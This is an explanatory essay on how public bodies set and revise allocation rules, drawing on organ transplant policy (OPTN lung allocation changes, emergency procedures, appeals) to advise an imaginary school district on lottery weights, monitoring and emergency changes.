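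Small numbers make it harder to tell whether a new rule has changed outcomes. A representative of the scientific registry warned the committee that deaths on the waiting list are too rare to show a change quickly, and that patients may instead be much sicker by the time they have surgery. School districts have the same problem. If 200 low-income children apply and about 60% usually get their first choice, chance alone could move that share by up to ten percentage points from one year to the next. Staff can get a clearer answer by running the old and new rules on the same year's applications.

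The imaginary district could turn the principles in its published record into checks like these:

| Agreed aim | Figure to publish each year | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income children have at least as good a chance of a first choice as others | Both groups' chances, averaged over many simulated lotteries | A gap of more than 3 points |
| Low-income children in the south don't lose seats | Their seats under the old and new rules, on the same applications | Any loss |
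| Staff follow the rule | Places given outside the published order, with the grounds | More than 1 place in 100 |

When a figure crosses its threshold, the panel should meet within a month. The last row matters because clerks who find the procedure too slow can undo criteria that a panel may have spent a year on. If that happens, the district should first ask why staff are skipping the order, since some of the causes may have nothing to do with the weights.

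### Appeals by individuals

An appeal can correct a rule's effect on one person, but when the resource is an organ, it usually disadvantages another patient. In 2013 a federal judge intervened for two children, Sarah and Javier, who were waiting for lungs under a rule that limited access to adult organs for children under 12. Several experts condemned the ruling as unfair to other candidates on the list, according to Good Morning America. OPTN responded by letting doctors ask a review board to give other children under 12 the same consideration. This was better than a series of court orders because families no longer needed a lawyer or a news campaign to make their case.

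Doctors can still ask a review board for extra points when the lung score misjudges a patient. When the weights changed in 2026, OPTN kept the exceptions that the board had already granted but scaled them down with the weights, according to OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*. A patient with an exception worth 20 of the old 25 points for urgency now has 18.9 of 23.6. The exception keeps its value relative to the other medical criteria, but not relative to distance. A school district that changes its weights should decide in advance whether existing exceptions carry over, and tell the families who have them.

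### Review dates and emergencies

A scheduled review can reopen any criterion, because everyone has had notice and nobody's application is pending. An emergency change should cover only what can't wait until the next review.

OPTN's emergency procedure has two good safeguards. Public comment must open within six months, and the change expires automatically after 12 months. Under the resolution, both periods start when the change takes effect, but in a February summary OPTN counted the six months from the board's approval (OPTN (2026)). The lung change took effect on 7 May, so its 12 months end in May 2027, but they would have ended in November 2026 if counted from approval. The change was not on the agenda for the board's August meeting (OPTN (2026)). Any public body can avoid this confusion by printing the expiry as a calendar date.

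Emergency powers are easier to justify against the spread of disease, where delay can mean that a patient receives an infected organ. The case is also stronger when experts make the request, as in June 2026, when OPTN's board had a vote scheduled on emergency actions that its own Disease Transmission Advisory Committee had recommended (OPTN (2026)).

Suppose a fire closes one of the imaginary district's schools after applications have opened. The board has to remove those seats and may need to add some elsewhere, but it doesn't need to change the weights. If a member proposes raising the weight on distance because the displaced families live close together, that proposal can wait for the June review. The written emergency rule should name who can act, limit the action to the immediate harm and set an end date. If staff need more than a few weeks to put a change into effect, the rule should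 also require comment before the change begins.

### When the responsible body may depart from an agreement

A panel can't bind an elected board forever. The board answers to every voter, including people the panel left out, and is legally responsible if the rule turns out to be unlawful. Participants can also be wrong, or agree on something that mainly suits themselves. But if a board can drop an agreement whenever it likes, critics are right to call participation a cover.

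If the board's reason already existed when officials invited people to take part, and officials could have known about it, they should have announced the limit at the start. Congress passed the law on age discrimination in 1975, more than 30 years before the kidney committee proposed age matching. The committee was right to drop the idea, but earlier legal advice would have avoided a round of work and comment.

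The lung decision does better on this test, because the rise in out-of-sequence allocation came after the 2023 score. The board had a new problem, the authority to act on it and some evidence, but it was wrong to leave out patients when it had time to hear them.

San Francisco has a weaker case for changing course. The board knew in 2018 that families found the lottery unpredictable, and it approved the zones partly to fix that. An elected board can still change its mind, especially after six years, and its voters can remove it. But it owes families an explanation of why zones would no longer work and what has happened to the diversity goal.

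Participants are owed a reply to their own reasons, as well as the board's reasons for doing something else. They should see a forecast of both versions, have a chance to respond before the change begins, and know when the board will look at it again. For the imaginary district, that could fit in one notice:

*The panel gave distance 23 points out of 100. For next year only, the board has set it at 30 and cut the other weights in proportion, because the county cancelled two bus routes after the panel voted. The panel wanted low income to count most, and it still does, at 42.7 points. Simulated results under both sets of weights are attached. Residents can comment until 31 October, before the rule freezes. The change ends on 31 August, unless the panel and the board both renew it at the June review.*

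A parent who reads this can check the bus timetable, compare the two sets of results and turn up in June. If the county restores the buses, everyone will know that the board's reason no longer applies.
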